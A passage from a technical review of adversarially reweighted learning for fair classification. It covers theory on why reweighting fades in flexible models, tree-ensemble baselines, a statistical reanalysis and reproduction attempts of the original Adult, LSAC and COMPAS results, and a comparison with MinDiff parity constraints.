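| Linear | Stay above some positive level | Maximum-margin classifier, if training loss goes to zero and the boundary's direction converges |
| Linear | Settle at positive constants | Maximum-margin classifier, with convergence proved |
| Very wide network with an L2 penalty | Settle at positive constants | Same decisions as one fixed classifier wherever that classifier is confident, if training loss stays small |

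The table has no row for a wide network trained without a penalty, because its parameters grow without limit and the approximation used in the proof no longer holds.

ARL meets the condition in the first row because it gives every example a minimum weight. It is less certain that ARL's weights settle, since alternating training can cycle. The theorem therefore covers a linear classifier trained with ARL if training converges, but it does not strictly cover ARL with a neural network.

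Zhai and colleagues also show that a weak penalty does not help. With squared error, if the penalised model's training loss stays below $\epsilon$, its predictions differ from those of ordinary training by at most an amount proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, plus an error that vanishes as the network widens. They illustrate this with a linear model and six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. Ordinary training, fixed weights and group DRO all ended at the same parameters when the penalty was 0.1. Raising it to 10 led them to different parameters, but the models no longer fitted the data.

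They acknowledge two main limits. The proofs cover only linear models and very wide networks, which may behave differently from the networks people use, and assume that training never stops early. They argue that early stopping is not a general solution, citing two large evaluations in which robust methods seldom beat ordinary training on realistic tasks. Because the model that training ends with depends on the examples and the starting parameters but not on the weights, they suggest collecting more data or starting from a better pretrained model.

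### Losses with heavier tails

Wang and colleagues, who explained weights as copies, argue that a flexible model can respond to weights, and that reweighting has little effect because of the shape of the loss. Let $z$ be the margin, which is large when the classifier is confidently right. Cross-entropy is then close to $e^{-z}$, so raising the margin by only 2.3 cancels a weight of ten. That difference hardly matters once the margins are large.

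They replace this exponential tail with a polynomial one, such as $1/z$, which falls much more slowly. In the two-borrower example, a weight of ten would make one margin $\sqrt[3]{10}$, or about 2.15, times the other, however long training continued. The cut-off would settle at 46.3.

The cube root also appears in their theory. They study two classes that form separate clusters, one with $\tau$ times as many training examples as the other. With a $1/z$ tail, weighting the rare class by about $\tau^3$ makes the test error approach zero under their assumptions. Weighting it by $\tau$, the usual choice, is not enough to balance the classes. In the same setting, the maximum-margin classifier has an error of at least one eighth if the imbalance is severe.

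They tested the weighted polynomial loss on images of cats and dogs, with ten times as many cats as dogs, and on a 2% sample of CelebA whose smallest group had 33 people. When they trained the networks to fit all the training data, this loss beat weighted cross-entropy on both datasets, by up to 9% in test accuracy. Both losses did better when they stopped training early, but the polynomial loss kept a statistically significant lead only on the cats and dogs.

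An ARL developer could easily change the loss in this way. But Wang and colleagues set their weights from the known sizes of the classes or groups, so they did not test whether an adversary would find useful weights. A heavier tail only ensures that the weights affect the classifier, including any weights on mislabelled examples.

### When ordinary training is already max-min fair

A flexible model may also not need reweighting. *When do Minimax-fair Learning and Empirical Risk Minimization Coincide?* (Singh, Kleindessner and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under two conditions, ordinary training already gives the worst-off group the lowest achievable training loss. Some function in the model family must recover each person's group from the features. The family must also contain, for any two of its classifiers, a third that uses the first for some people and the second for everyone else. A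 decision tree of unlimited depth can combine classifiers this way by splitting on the group first.

Suppose ordinary training did not serve some group as well as possible. The developer could then switch to a better classifier for that group alone and leave everyone else's predictions unchanged. This would lower the average loss, but ordinary training had already made that loss as low as possible, so it must already serve every group as well as possible.

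Singh and colleagues prove that when the features identify only some of a group's members, with no false matches, ordinary training is optimal for the members they identify. They also cover groups that differ only in their features, for which a sufficiently flexible model needs no reweighting.

As with the unrestricted classifier discussed earlier, ARL adds little when the group can be identified from the features alone. It can help more when identifying the group also requires the class label, or when the model is too simple to use the group information in the features.

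Singh and colleagues tested the theory on 36 datasets with five types of model, comparing ordinary training with a max-min method that used group labels. For all five types, the results on test data ruled out the possibility that ordinary training lowered the worst-off group's accuracy by an average of one percentage point or more relative to the max-min method. These models had the group as a feature. When the researchers removed that feature and retested four of the types on slightly fewer datasets, the results again ruled out a gap that large.

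The result is reassuring for ordinary training but only partly supports the theory. Logistic regression and linear support vector machines also passed, even though they are not flexible enough to meet the second condition. The groups in these datasets may seldom need different classifiers, or the max-min method may have failed to find the best solution. Singh and colleagues suspect optimisation problems with the neural networks, where some max-min models had very low accuracy. When they measured log loss instead of accuracy, logistic regression did not pass, as one would expect of a simple model. The 36 datasets also provide less independent evidence than their number suggests, because 24 of them are versions of the same US census data, from four states.

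### Tree ensembles as a baseline

An ensemble of decision trees is the obvious flexible alternative to a neural network on tabular data. In *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees*, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2022) compared four kinds of tree ensemble with DRO, DORO, group DRO and several other robust or fairness-enhancing methods, but not ARL. They trained more than 340,000 configurations of 17 types of model on eight datasets, including Adult and COMPAS.

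The tree ensembles had no mechanism for protecting any group, yet they matched or beat the other methods on worst-group accuracy in almost every comparison. Only DORO on Adult and a fairness constraint on a dataset about crime in US communities did better, and neither lead was statistically significant. On three of the four largest datasets, XGBoost, a popular tree method, was significantly better than the DRO methods in both overall and worst-group accuracy.

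The trees also took much less computation to train. On the largest dataset, Gardner and colleagues trained about 12,000 XGBoost configurations in one day on one processor, while 3,250 runs of DRO took 58 days of GPU time. The trees' results also depended less on how a developer chose among the trained models. When they selected models by loss on the worst-served part of the data instead of by average accuracy, the worst-group accuracy of DRO and group DRO fell sharply, while that of the trees barely changed.

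The comparison doesn't separate the effect of trees from the effect of reweighting, because every robust method used a neural network, and neural networks often do worse than trees on tabular data. The group with the worst accuracy may also differ from the group that ARL helps. On Adult, accuracy is probably lowest for White men, whose incomes are the hardest to predict, whereas Black women had the lowest AUC. Still, a tree ensemble is a sensible baseline for ARL because it needs no adversary and no group labels for training. The published form of ARL cannot train a tree ensemble, because its learner has to take small gradient steps.

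### Where ARL can make a lasting difference

These negative results mostly don't apply to Lahoti and colleagues' experiments. With 100 input columns, their small network would have about 8,600 parameters, while Adult has about 28,500 training examples. Even good classifiers misclassify roughly 15% of people in Adult. A network of this size cannot memorise so many exceptions, so the adversary's weights can have a lasting effect. The network's limited capacity also suggests trying a more flexible model to see whether the problem goes away.

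Reweighting also changes a flexible model when people with identical features have different outcomes, because no model can then fit them all. Such overlap between classes is common in data with a few coarse features and rare in images or text.

With large pretrained models, ARL's effect depends on stopping early. Fine-tuning usually lasts three or four epochs, which is short enough for the example weights to matter, but how much they matter depends on when training stops. Choosing the stopping time by average accuracy can severely hurt the worst-off group, as Michel and colleagues found with P-DRO.

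Byrd and Lipton's comparison of random starts suggests a way to check whether ARL has changed a classifier's decisions without knowing anyone's group. A developer can train the classifier once with ARL and once with equal weights, then count how many people in new data get different decisions. The developer can then make the same count for two classifiers trained with equal weights from different starting parameters. If the first count is no higher than the second, the adversary's weights have had no detectable effect on decisions.

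## Measured results and attempts to repeat them

On the Adult data, ARL made a classifier much better at ranking women by income. On the other two datasets, Lahoti and colleagues measured only small gains and losses. Others who later trained ARL got scores close to the original ones or to those from ordinary training, but none showed a clear advantage over ordinary training.

### The original experiments

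Lahoti and colleagues split each dataset at random, using 70% of the people for training and 30% for testing. They chose the settings for each method by five-fold cross-validation. They divided the training data into five parts, trained a model on four and tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this until each part had been used for testing. They kept the settings with the highest overall AUC, trained each model ten times from different starting parameters, and averaged its scores on the test data.

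The two tested versions of DRO differ in how the threshold $\eta$ was set. One used the tuning procedure of Hashimoto and colleagues, and the other used the value with the highest overall AUC.

| Dataset | Method | AUC | AUC(min) | AUC(minority) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Ordinary training | 0.898 | 0.867 | 0.875 |
| | DRO, original tuning | 0.874 | 0.843 | 0.891 |
| | DRO, tuned for AUC | 0.899 | 0.869 | 0.933 |
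| | ARL | 0.907 | 0.881 | 0.942 |
| LSAC | Ordinary training | 0.813 | 0.790 | 0.824 |
| | DRO, original tuning | 0.662 | 0.638 | 0.677 |
| | DRO, tuned for AUC | 0.709 | 0.683 | 0.729 |
| | ARL | 0.823 | 0.798 | 0.832 |
| COMPAS | Ordinary training | 0.748 | 0.674 | 0.774 |
| | DRO, original tuning | 0.619 | 0.572 | 0.593 |
| | DRO, tuned for AUC | 0.699 | 0.616 | 0.704 |
| | ARL | 0.743 | 0.658 | 0.785 |

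ARL's largest gain over ordinary training was for Black women in the Adult data, whose AUC rose from 0.875 to 0.942. The test data include roughly 590 Black women, about 35 of whom earned more than $50,000. Within this group, the model ranked an average of about 69 lower-earning women above each high earner under ordinary training, compared with about 32 under ARL.

Even with ARL, this ranking would place about 32 lower-earning women and only about 17 other high earners above the average high earner. A NeurIPS reviewer of Lahoti and colleagues' paper thought it "a bit strong" to call AUC robust to class imbalance, and mentioned precision-recall curves as a possible alternative when positives are very rare. These curves show what share of the people a classifier selects are true positives, and that share would still be low for Black women.

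### How much of the gain could be chance

Chance affects these scores partly through the starting parameters, whose effect the ten runs were meant to average out. Black women's AUC varied noticeably between runs, but an average over ten runs varies much less, so a gain of 0.067 is far too large to come from the starting parameters.

The other source of uncertainty is the choice of people in the test data. More runs do not reduce it, because the score depends on the same 35 or so high-earning Black women every time. If two of them moved from the bottom of the ranking to the top, the AUC would rise by 0.057. The usual formula for the sampling error of an AUC gives a standard error of about 0.04 for ordinary training and 0.03 for ARL. The gain is therefore about 1.4 standard errors if the two models' errors are unrelated, and about 2 if they are moderately correlated, which is likely because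 both models were tested on the same people. This rough calculation suggests that a different random split could have produced a noticeably smaller gain.

The evidence is better for White women, a much larger group. The table gives each group's average AUC on Adult and the standard deviation over ten runs.

| Group | Ordinary training | DRO, tuned for AUC | ARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 0.879 ± 0.001 | 0.869 ± 0.001 | 0.881 ± 0.001 |
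| White women | 0.881 ± 0.002 | 0.925 ± 0.001 | 0.927 ± 0.002 |
| Black men | 0.914 ± 0.004 | 0.909 ± 0.002 | 0.917 ± 0.002 |
| Black women | 0.875 ± 0.024 | 0.933 ± 0.001 | 0.942 ± 0.013 |

The test data include roughly 400 high-earning White women. White women's gain of 0.046 is more than three standard errors by the same formula, even if the two models' errors are unrelated. ARL therefore benefited women of both races on Adult, and this benefit is unlikely to be due to chance in how the data were split. Men of both races gained almost nothing.

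On LSAC, the smallest group gained 0.008, but the standard error for a group of that size is about 0.03, so the result is compatible with a small benefit, no effect, or some harm.

### Where the text and the tables differ

In their text, Lahoti and colleagues report a gain of 2 percentage points in AUC(min) on Adult, but their table shows 1.4. They also report a gain of 6.5 points for the smallest group, but the table shows 6.7.

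The 1.4 points are easy to misread. Under ordinary training, AUC(min) is 0.867, which is lower than the average AUC of any of the four groups. This can happen if AUC(min) is the average of the lowest group AUC from each run. Black women's AUC varied so much that it was well below White men's 0.879 in some runs and above it in others. If the variation followed a normal distribution, the lower of the two scores would average 0.867, the same as the reported figure.

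With ARL, White men had the lowest AUC, at 0.881, up 0.002, and Black women scored far higher. AUC(min) rose mainly because Black women no longer had the lowest score in a typical run. When each group's AUC is averaged over the ten runs, the lowest average rose from 0.875 to 0.881. This is a small improvement in max-min fairness, although the improvement for women was large.

On COMPAS, the ARL paper reports "no notable difference" in AUC(min) between ARL and ordinary training, but the score was 0.674 with ordinary training and 0.658 with ARL. That loss of 1.6 points is larger than the gain on Adult. White women had the lowest AUC under both versions of DRO, and probably under the other methods too. They are also the smallest of the four groups, although the AUC(minority) column gives the AUC for Black women. ARL therefore probably raised the AUC for Black women by 1.1 points and lowered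 it for White women. Neither change is reliable. The test data include only about 170 White women, so the standard error of their AUC is about 0.04.

Lahoti and colleagues write that ARL achieved the best AUC(minority) on all three datasets. But the COMPAS column is not for the smallest group. If it were, ARL would probably have been best on only two datasets.

### Whether DRO had a fair chance

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) did worse than ordinary training on LSAC and COMPAS by every measure in the table. The first NeurIPS reviewer noted this weak performance and asked about results on datasets where DRO has a clear benefit.

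DRO weights examples by how far their losses exceed $\eta$. At $\eta=0$, an example whose correct class has a predicted probability of 0.1 gets 22 times the weight of one where that probability is 0.9. At $\eta=-10$, it gets only 1.2 times the weight. As $\eta$ falls further, the weights become nearly equal and DRO approaches ordinary training.

A developer who tunes $\eta$ for overall AUC over a wide enough range should therefore do about as well as ordinary training, because a very low $\eta$ reproduces it. This happened on Adult, where the tuned version had an AUC of 0.899 and ordinary training 0.898, but on LSAC the tuned version scored 0.709 and ordinary training 0.813. The formula and the scores suggest that either the search left out sufficiently low values or something went wrong in training. Lahoti and colleagues say only that they searched the range of settings in Hashimoto and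 colleagues' paper. A search limited to values of zero or more would never have come close to ordinary training.

The spread across runs in the LSAC results is also odd. With the tuned version of DRO, the AUC for men had a standard deviation of 0.0003, about a tenth of the standard deviation under ordinary training. Neural networks that start from different parameters seldom produce such similar results. This is more typical of a model with a single best solution, such as logistic regression, though every method reportedly used the same network architecture.

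ARL's 11-point lead over the tuned DRO on LSAC is therefore weak evidence that ARL's idea is better. On Adult, where the DRO baseline worked properly, ARL's lead was 0.9 points for Black women, 0.2 for White women and 1.2 for White men. DRO thus achieved most of the improvement for women on Adult without relying on groups being computationally identifiable.

Lahoti and colleagues suspect that DRO did badly on COMPAS because it concentrated on people with wrong class labels. That may be right, but they offer no similar reason for LSAC, where DRO fell just as far behind.

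### How much of the gain is class balancing

On the Adult dataset, ARL mostly gave more weight to high earners, so a developer might get the same result by simply increasing their weight directly. Two sets of experiments provide evidence about this possibility.

In the first set, Lahoti and colleagues compared ARL with inverse probability weighting (IPW), with weights based either on each person's group or on both their group and class label. In the second set, they changed the inputs to ARL's adversary. The table gives overall AUC on Adult and AUC(minority) on all three datasets.

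| Weights depend on | Adult, overall | Adult, minority | LSAC, minority | COMPAS, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary training) | 0.898 | 0.875 | 0.824 | 0.774 |
| Group, by IPW | 0.897 | 0.883 | 0.775 | 0.759 |
| Group and class label, by IPW | 0.897 | 0.932 | 0.785 | 0.764 |
| Group, by adversary | 0.900 | 0.879 | 0.846 | 0.768 |
| Group and class label, by adversary | 0.907 | 0.907 | 0.845 | 0.771 |
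| Features, group and class label, by adversary | 0.907 | 0.932 | 0.838 | 0.778 |
| Features and class label (standard ARL) | 0.907 | 0.942 | 0.832 | 0.785 |

On Adult, weights based only on race and sex did little to improve AUC for Black women, whether IPW or the adversary set them. Adding the class label raised the group's AUC by 4.9 points with IPW and by 2.8 with the adversary. IPW with the class label, which uses fixed weights and no adversary, reached 0.932, which accounts for 5.7 points of ARL's 6.7-point gain. The remaining point is smaller than the standard deviation of ARL's score across runs.

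This is good evidence that most of the effect came from the class label, but it does not show that balancing the classes alone would have been enough. IPW by group and class label also balances the groups within each class, because it gives the same total weight to each of the eight combinations of four groups and two classes. The 80 or so high-earning Black women in the training data together count as much as the more than 10,000 lower-earning White men.

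IPW left overall AUC on Adult unchanged, whereas every version of the adversary that was given the class label raised it to 0.907, including one given only race, sex and the label. Learned weights were therefore better than fixed ones for overall AUC, even when the adversary was not given the other features.

Lahoti and colleagues did not report results for IPW by class label alone, the obvious control, or for an adversary that sees only the class label. Neither method needs group labels, so the developers ARL is meant to help could use either. If a fixed weight of 4 for every high earner gave women about the same AUC as ARL, the adversary would add computation for little gain over a single fixed weight. If the fixed weight gave women a much lower AUC, that would be the best evidence so far that the features help the adversary find people the model serves badly.

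Class balancing explains little on LSAC. About nine in ten students passed the exam, so the classes are even less balanced than in Adult, yet adding the class label raised the smallest group's AUC by only one point with IPW and not at all with the adversary. The explanation fits COMPAS better, because 45% of people in that dataset were re-arrested, which leaves little class imbalance for ARL to correct. This alone could explain why ARL didn't help there, even if wrong labels and hard-to-identify groups played no part. Three datasets are too few to tell these explanations apart.

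The IPW results on LSAC also raise doubts about IPW as a baseline. Weighting by group lowered the smallest group's AUC by 4.9 points, although it was meant to give that group more influence. An adversary with the same information raised it by 2.2 points. One possible reason is that the smallest group makes up less than 3% of the data, so IPW gives each member a weight of more than 35. In small batches, a few such people can make the model's updates vary widely from step to step. ARL instead spreads half the total weight evenly across all examples.

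Lahoti and colleagues stress that ARL often beat IPW without the group labels that IPW used, but on LSAC ordinary training beat IPW too. They also describe ARL's results as comparable to or better than IPW's on every dataset. On COMPAS, however, ARL's AUC(min) was 0.658, compared with 0.679 for IPW by group.

Group labels would have helped ARL's adversary on COMPAS. The three versions given race and sex had an AUC(min) between 0.673 and 0.681, about the same as ordinary training, and only the standard version scored lower than ordinary training. On Adult, adding race and sex to the standard version lowered the AUC for Black women from 0.942 to 0.932, but the difference is within the variation between runs.

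### Attempts to repeat the results

Fihey and Messin, the Institut Polytechnique de Paris students mentioned earlier who had trouble with the released code, repeated the experiments. They first ran the original code with its default settings, and its AUC on LSAC (0.518) and COMPAS (0.536) was little better than on Adult. They then used better settings, which raised the scores but left them below the published ones. Finally, they wrote their own version in PyTorch, a different software library, and searched for good settings themselves. This version came close to the published scores on Adult and LSAC.

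The match was poorer on COMPAS, where every AUC measure was lower than Lahoti and colleagues had reported for ordinary training. Fihey and Messin suggest that the dataset's small size makes its results more variable.

Fihey and Messin also tested whether their version of ARL beat a simple baseline. Their fairness measures improved, but no difference had a p-value below 0.05, the conventional limit for statistical significance. This does not prove that ARL has no effect. The rough calculation for Black women on Adult implies a p-value between 0.05 and 0.16 even if the full published gain is real. Fihey and Messin cite a method for comparing two AUCs measured on the same people, and any method that accounts for the small number of high-earning Black women would have trouble detecting the gain.

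Another possibility is that their baseline ranked women better than the original baseline did. The published gain for women is the difference between an AUC of 0.930 with ARL and a low 0.882 with ordinary training. Tuned DRO reached 0.928 for women, so the baseline may be the unusual result on Adult. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* explains why this should be checked.

This 2023 study of fair classification argues that claims about a baseline's unfairness need to be checked by experiment, because papers use them to show that a new method is an improvement. Its researchers tried to reproduce the experiments in many well-cited theoretical papers on fairness and almost always failed, usually because the code was unavailable. ARL's code is public but doesn't include the tuned settings.

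A separate GitHub project, TomFrederik's *Reproducibility Project*, re-implements ARL in PyTorch and supplies tuned settings, training logs and a notebook that reruns everything except the search for those settings. It also extends ARL to EMNIST, a collection of handwritten character images. The project's description covers its aims but not whether its results agreed with the original ones.

Pasi, Belletti and Stricescu also worked on ARL in a student project at the University of Bologna. Their abstract repeats the original paper's claims and gives no figures, so it adds little to the evidence.

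### Comparisons by developers of other methods

Wang and colleagues trained ARL to compare it with VFair, their method for reducing the spread of losses without raising the average. They measured accuracy on four datasets and F1 on two where one class is rare. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, and recall, the true positive rate. The table gives their results for everyone and for the worst-off known group.

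| Dataset | Measure | Ordinary training (all / worst group) | ARL (all / worst group) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Accuracy | 84.67% / 80.20% | 84.60% / 80.11% |
| Law school | Accuracy | 85.59% / 74.49% | 85.27% / 74.78% |
| COMPAS | Accuracy | 66.70% / 63.20% | 66.65% / 63.27% |
| CelebA | Accuracy | 92.80% / 89.77% | 93.26% / 89.84% |
| Adult | F1 | 75.02 / 72.17 | 74.90 / 71.85 |
| CelebA | F1 | 91.40 / 70.17 | 91.60 / 70.39 |

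ARL made almost no difference. On the first three datasets, the standard deviation of the worst group's accuracy over ten runs was 0.8 to 2.1 points, larger than any difference between the two methods.

Part of this similarity comes from how Wang and colleagues decided when to stop training. They wanted to know how much fairness each method could achieve without reducing overall performance, so for each one they kept the model whose average loss was closest to that of a fully trained ordinary classifier. For ARL, this means keeping the model from the point in training where the adversary's effect on average loss is least visible. However, the rule does not force every method to behave like ordinary training. Under the same rule, VFair reached an F1 of 75.70 for the worst group on CelebA, about five points higher than ARL.

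Wang and colleagues also gave ARL's adversary a hidden layer of 32 units, whereas Lahoti and colleagues found that a linear adversary worked best. The larger adversary does not seem to have produced the class-balancing weights that the original one learned on Adult. Weights of 4 for high earners and 1 for everyone else would make the classifier label many more people as high earners and would noticeably change its accuracy. Wang and colleagues found that ARL's accuracy was nearly identical to that of ordinary training, and when they sorted the training examples by loss, the two methods' curves lay close together on every classification dataset. They do not report ARL's weights, but these results suggest that either their adversary learned much more even weights or the stopping rule picked a model that the weights had hardly affected.

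Wang and colleagues compared the accuracy of the worst group and did not measure AUC. On Adult, the group with the lowest accuracy is probably White men. ARL raised their AUC by only 0.002 in the original experiments, so a comparison of worst-group accuracy would have shown almost no benefit in those experiments either. The large gain was in how well the classifier ranked women. The results from Wang and colleagues are strong evidence that ARL does not reliably help the group with the lowest accuracy, but they do not contradict the original result for women.

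In another test, they randomly divided the people in the test data into 4, 10 or 20 groups, repeated this 100 times, and ranked ordinary training, ARL and VFair by their prediction errors. VFair usually came first, and ARL and ordinary training again nearly tied. One would expect that tie even if ARL worked as intended, because the people in a random group share no features for an adversary to find.

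They also trained the methods to predict numbers. For the law school and COMPAS data, they treated the class label as the number 0 or 1 and measured the squared error. A model that predicts 0.5 for everyone has an error of 0.25. The table lists the average error, then the worst group's error. Communities and Crime records crime rates in US communities, and AgeDB contains photographs of faces labelled by age. Errors are not comparable across datasets.

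| Dataset | Ordinary training | ARL | DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law school | 0.129 / 0.198 | 0.129 / 0.197 | 0.249 / 0.250 |
| COMPAS | 0.231 / 0.245 | 0.227 / 0.243 | 0.250 / 0.251 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.412 / 1.097 | 0.404 / 1.090 | 0.993 / 2.575 |
| AgeDB | 0.043 / 0.043 | 0.051 / 0.053 | 0.177 / 0.180 |

ARL again stayed close to ordinary training. Its error was slightly higher on AgeDB, but the runs there varied by more than the difference.

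DRO collapsed to a nearly constant prediction on the law school and COMPAS data, the two datasets where it also did badly in the original experiments. Wang and colleagues had given it the true size of the smallest group. Li and colleagues attribute DRO's poor accuracy in their own tests to the small group sizes in these datasets, because a smaller size lets DRO concentrate on fewer people. Together with the overlarge constant in its formula, this makes DRO easy to beat unless a developer tunes $\eta$ carefully. Outperforming an untuned DRO is therefore weak evidence for ARL or any newer method.

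Wang and colleagues' accuracy figures for DRO on COMPAS are clearly wrong. They report 24.97% overall and 25.05% for the worst group, but accuracy for the worst group cannot exceed overall accuracy when the groups cover everyone. Both figures equal DRO's squared errors multiplied by 100, so the researchers seem to have copied the wrong row. This does not affect the figures for ARL, but it is a reason to be cautious about small differences in the tables.

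Li and colleagues, three of whom also developed VFair, compared ARL with a version of their own reweighting method that removes outliers. They chose COMPAS and CelebA because they considered both to contain outliers, and they ran ARL with its default settings. They report that ARL did slightly worse, which they attribute to ARL not using the size of the smallest group. As in Martinez and colleagues' tests of BPF, the researchers had more reason to find good settings for their own method than for ARL. The comparison did not include ordinary training, so it does not show whether ARL improved on a classifier trained with equal weights.

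## Comparison with fairness constraints that use group labels

A developer who has group labels, even for only part of the training data, can require some rate to be equal across groups. ARL has a different goal, so the two approaches can favour different classifiers.

### Three parity constraints

Let $\hat y$ be the classifier's decision, $y$ the class label and $s$ the group label, which is 0 or 1. *Demographic parity* requires the same share of positive decisions in both groups:

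$$P(\hat y=1\mid s=0)=P(\hat y=1\mid s=1)$$

*Equal opportunity* requires equal true positive rates:

$$P(\hat y=1\mid y=1,s=0)=P(\hat y=1\mid y=1,s=1)$$

*Proxy Fairness* (2018) gives this version. Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Putting Fairness Principles into Practice*, use the same name for equal false positive rates, which replaces $y=1$ with $y=0$ in the formula. They do so because a positive prediction in their application leads to action against a user. *Equalised odds* requires both rates to be equal:

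$$P(\hat y=1\mid y=k,s=0)=P(\hat y=1\mid y=k,s=1)\quad\text{for }k=0\text{ and }k=1$$

In the lending example, both groups have the same distribution of scores, so any single cut-off satisfies demographic parity, including the cut-off of 50, which produces errors only in the small group. With one cut-off for everyone, the lender can satisfy equalised odds only by approving all applicants or none. If the lender could see group labels and use a cut-off of 50 for the large group and 30 for the small one, it would make no errors and satisfy equalised odds. But it would approve 50% of the large group and 70% of the small one, which breaks demographic parity.

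### How MinDiff enters training

Separate cut-offs require a group label for every applicant. MinDiff needs labels only during training, and only for some of the examples. Beutel and colleagues introduced the method, and Prost, Qian and colleagues (2019), in *Toward a better trade-off between performance and fairness with kernel-based distribution matching*, gave it its name. It adds a penalty to the ordinary loss:

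$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_i \ell(h_\theta(x_i),y_i)+\gamma\,\big|\mathrm{Corr}\big(h_\theta(x),s\mid y=0\big)\big|$$

In each batch, the method computes the correlation between predictions and group labels for the negative examples whose groups are known. The learner is trained to lower both the loss and this correlation. The developer sets $\gamma$ to control how much accuracy to give up for a smaller gap. To target false negatives instead, the developer can apply the penalty to the positive examples, as *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime* (2022) does.

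Suppose a batch contains four negative examples. The classifier gives the two in group 0 probabilities of 0.1 and 0.3, and the two in group 1 probabilities of 0.5 and 0.7. The correlation between predicted probability and group is 0.89, so the penalty pushes the groups' predictions together. If both groups end up with 0.3 and 0.5, the correlation is zero.

The correlation would also be zero if group 0 had predictions of 0.4 and 0.4 and group 1 had 0.1 and 0.7, because the averages are equal. But at a cut-off of 0.5, the false positive rates would be 0% and 50%. Prost and colleagues therefore replace the correlation with the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), which compares whole distributions and is zero only when they match. It adds the average similarity of predictions within each group and subtracts twice the average similarity between groups. With their measure of similarity, $e^{-(a-b)^2/0.1^2}$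 for predictions $a$ and $b$, the MMD in this example is about 1.5.

The choice of penalty matters a great deal. On the Adult data, Prost and colleagues found that the correlation penalty could cut the gap in false positive rates between men and women from 0.14 to 0.02, but accuracy fell from 85% to 65%. A model that predicted "under $50,000" for everyone would have been about 76% accurate with no gap. The MMD penalty brought the gap below 0.01 and kept accuracy above 83%. In a production classifier, the protected group's false positive rate was 5.2 times the majority's with the correlation penalty and 2.8 times with MMD.

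### Closing a gap or raising the worst-off group

Suppose a hospital can choose between two models for detecting cancer. The first finds 70% of cancers in group A and 70% in group B. The second finds 95% in A and 75% in B. If the hospital wanted the smallest gap between groups, it would choose the first model, even though that model misses more cancers in both. Under max-min fairness, the hospital would choose the second and accept a gap of 20 points.

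If the hospital's current model finds 90% in A and 70% in B, switching to the first model closes the gap only by lowering group A's rate to 70%. Max-min fairness allows this switch but gives no reason to make it, since the worst-off group's rate is 70% either way. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) describes a stricter version that would rule out the switch because it also requires Pareto efficiency, as BPF does.

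Something similar seems to have happened in a real product when Beutel and colleagues used MinDiff on a Google classifier that flags items for breaking a product policy. For the first of two protected groups, the ratio of the group's false positive rate to that of other users fell from 1.44 to 1.05. For the second group, the ratio fell to 1.11, but the group's own false positive rate did not fall. The ratio must therefore have shrunk because the classifier wrongly flagged other users more often. Beutel and colleagues acknowledge the problem and call for work on accuracy as well as gaps between groups.

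### ARL against MinDiff

Lahoti and colleagues compared ARL with MinDiff, using one penalty for sex and another for race. The table also includes their scores for ordinary training. The second column of scores is the unweighted average of the groups' AUCs.

| Dataset | Method | AUC | Group average | AUC(min) | AUC(minority) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Ordinary training | 0.898 | 0.891 | 0.867 | 0.875 |
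| | MinDiff | 0.847 | 0.856 | 0.835 | 0.863 |
| | ARL | 0.907 | 0.915 | 0.881 | 0.942 |
| LSAC | Ordinary training | 0.813 | 0.813 | 0.790 | 0.824 |
| | MinDiff | 0.826 | 0.825 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| | ARL | 0.823 | 0.820 | 0.798 | 0.832 |
| COMPAS | Ordinary training | 0.748 | 0.730 | 0.674 | 0.774 |
| | MinDiff | 0.730 | 0.712 | 0.645 | 0.748 |
| | ARL | 0.743 | 0.727 | 0.658 | 0.785 |

ARL scored well above MinDiff on Adult and slightly above it on COMPAS, where ordinary training beat both on three of the four measures. On LSAC, MinDiff had the highest score on every measure, but led ARL by less than a percentage point. Lahoti and colleagues conclude that MinDiff narrows gaps at the expense of overall performance and without helping the worst-off group, but on LSAC it raised both AUC(min) and overall AUC by more than ARL did.

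The ARL paper reports that MinDiff's gaps in false positive rates across the three datasets ranged from 0.02 to 0.05 by sex and from 0.01 to 0.19 by race. It gives no gaps for ARL or ordinary training, so the comparison evaluates both methods on ARL's goal but only MinDiff on its own goal of removing these gaps. The gap of 0.19 is also large for a method with that goal.

ARL might well have done badly on this measure. The class-balancing weights it learned on Adult tend to make a classifier label more people as high earners. The extra false positives would probably fall mainly on men, who are more likely to look like high earners, and this would widen the gap between the sexes.

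MinDiff's weak result on Adult may also come from its settings. With a small enough $\gamma$, MinDiff is almost ordinary training, so tuning it for overall AUC should have given a score near 0.898 instead of 0.847. Lahoti and colleagues do not say how they set $\gamma$. They cite the paper that introduced the correlation penalty, the version that lost so much accuracy on Adult in Prost and colleagues' tests. Whichever version they used, one method's score on Adult is weak evidence about parity constraints in general.

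### Equal AUCs with unequal error rates

Lahoti and colleagues also chose AUC because it takes both false positives and false negatives into account. But AUC can miss unequal error rates at the cut-off in use, as the lending example showed, and this can happen with imperfect rankings too. The table shows two made-up groups of four people each. Group B's scores come from dividing the odds in group A by six.

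| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of the positives | 0.8, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.1 |
| Scores of the negatives | 0.6, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.04 |
| AUC | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| True positive rate at a cut-off of 0.5 | 50% | 0% |
| False positive rate at a cut-off of 0.5 | 50% | 0% |

Dividing the odds of everyone in group B by the same number leaves their order unchanged, so the AUC within the group stays the same, but nobody in the group gets a positive decision. Two groups can also have equal error rates at a cut-off of 0.5 but different AUCs, because the classifier may order people on either side of the cut-off better in one group than in the other.

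On Adult, MinDiff lowered the average of the groups' own AUCs by 3.5 points, so it worsened the ranking within at least one group. A drop in overall AUC alone would not show this. Overall AUC also compares positives in one group with negatives in the other, so a parity penalty that only shifted one group's scores could lower it without worsening the ranking within either group.

The original comparison reports only AUC for both methods, so it cannot show which gives fairer decisions. The survey by Wang and colleagues also lists AUC as the only measure in ARL's evaluation. A better comparison would report each group's error rates at the cut-off used for decisions, for both methods and for ordinary training.

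### Chai and colleagues' parity measurements

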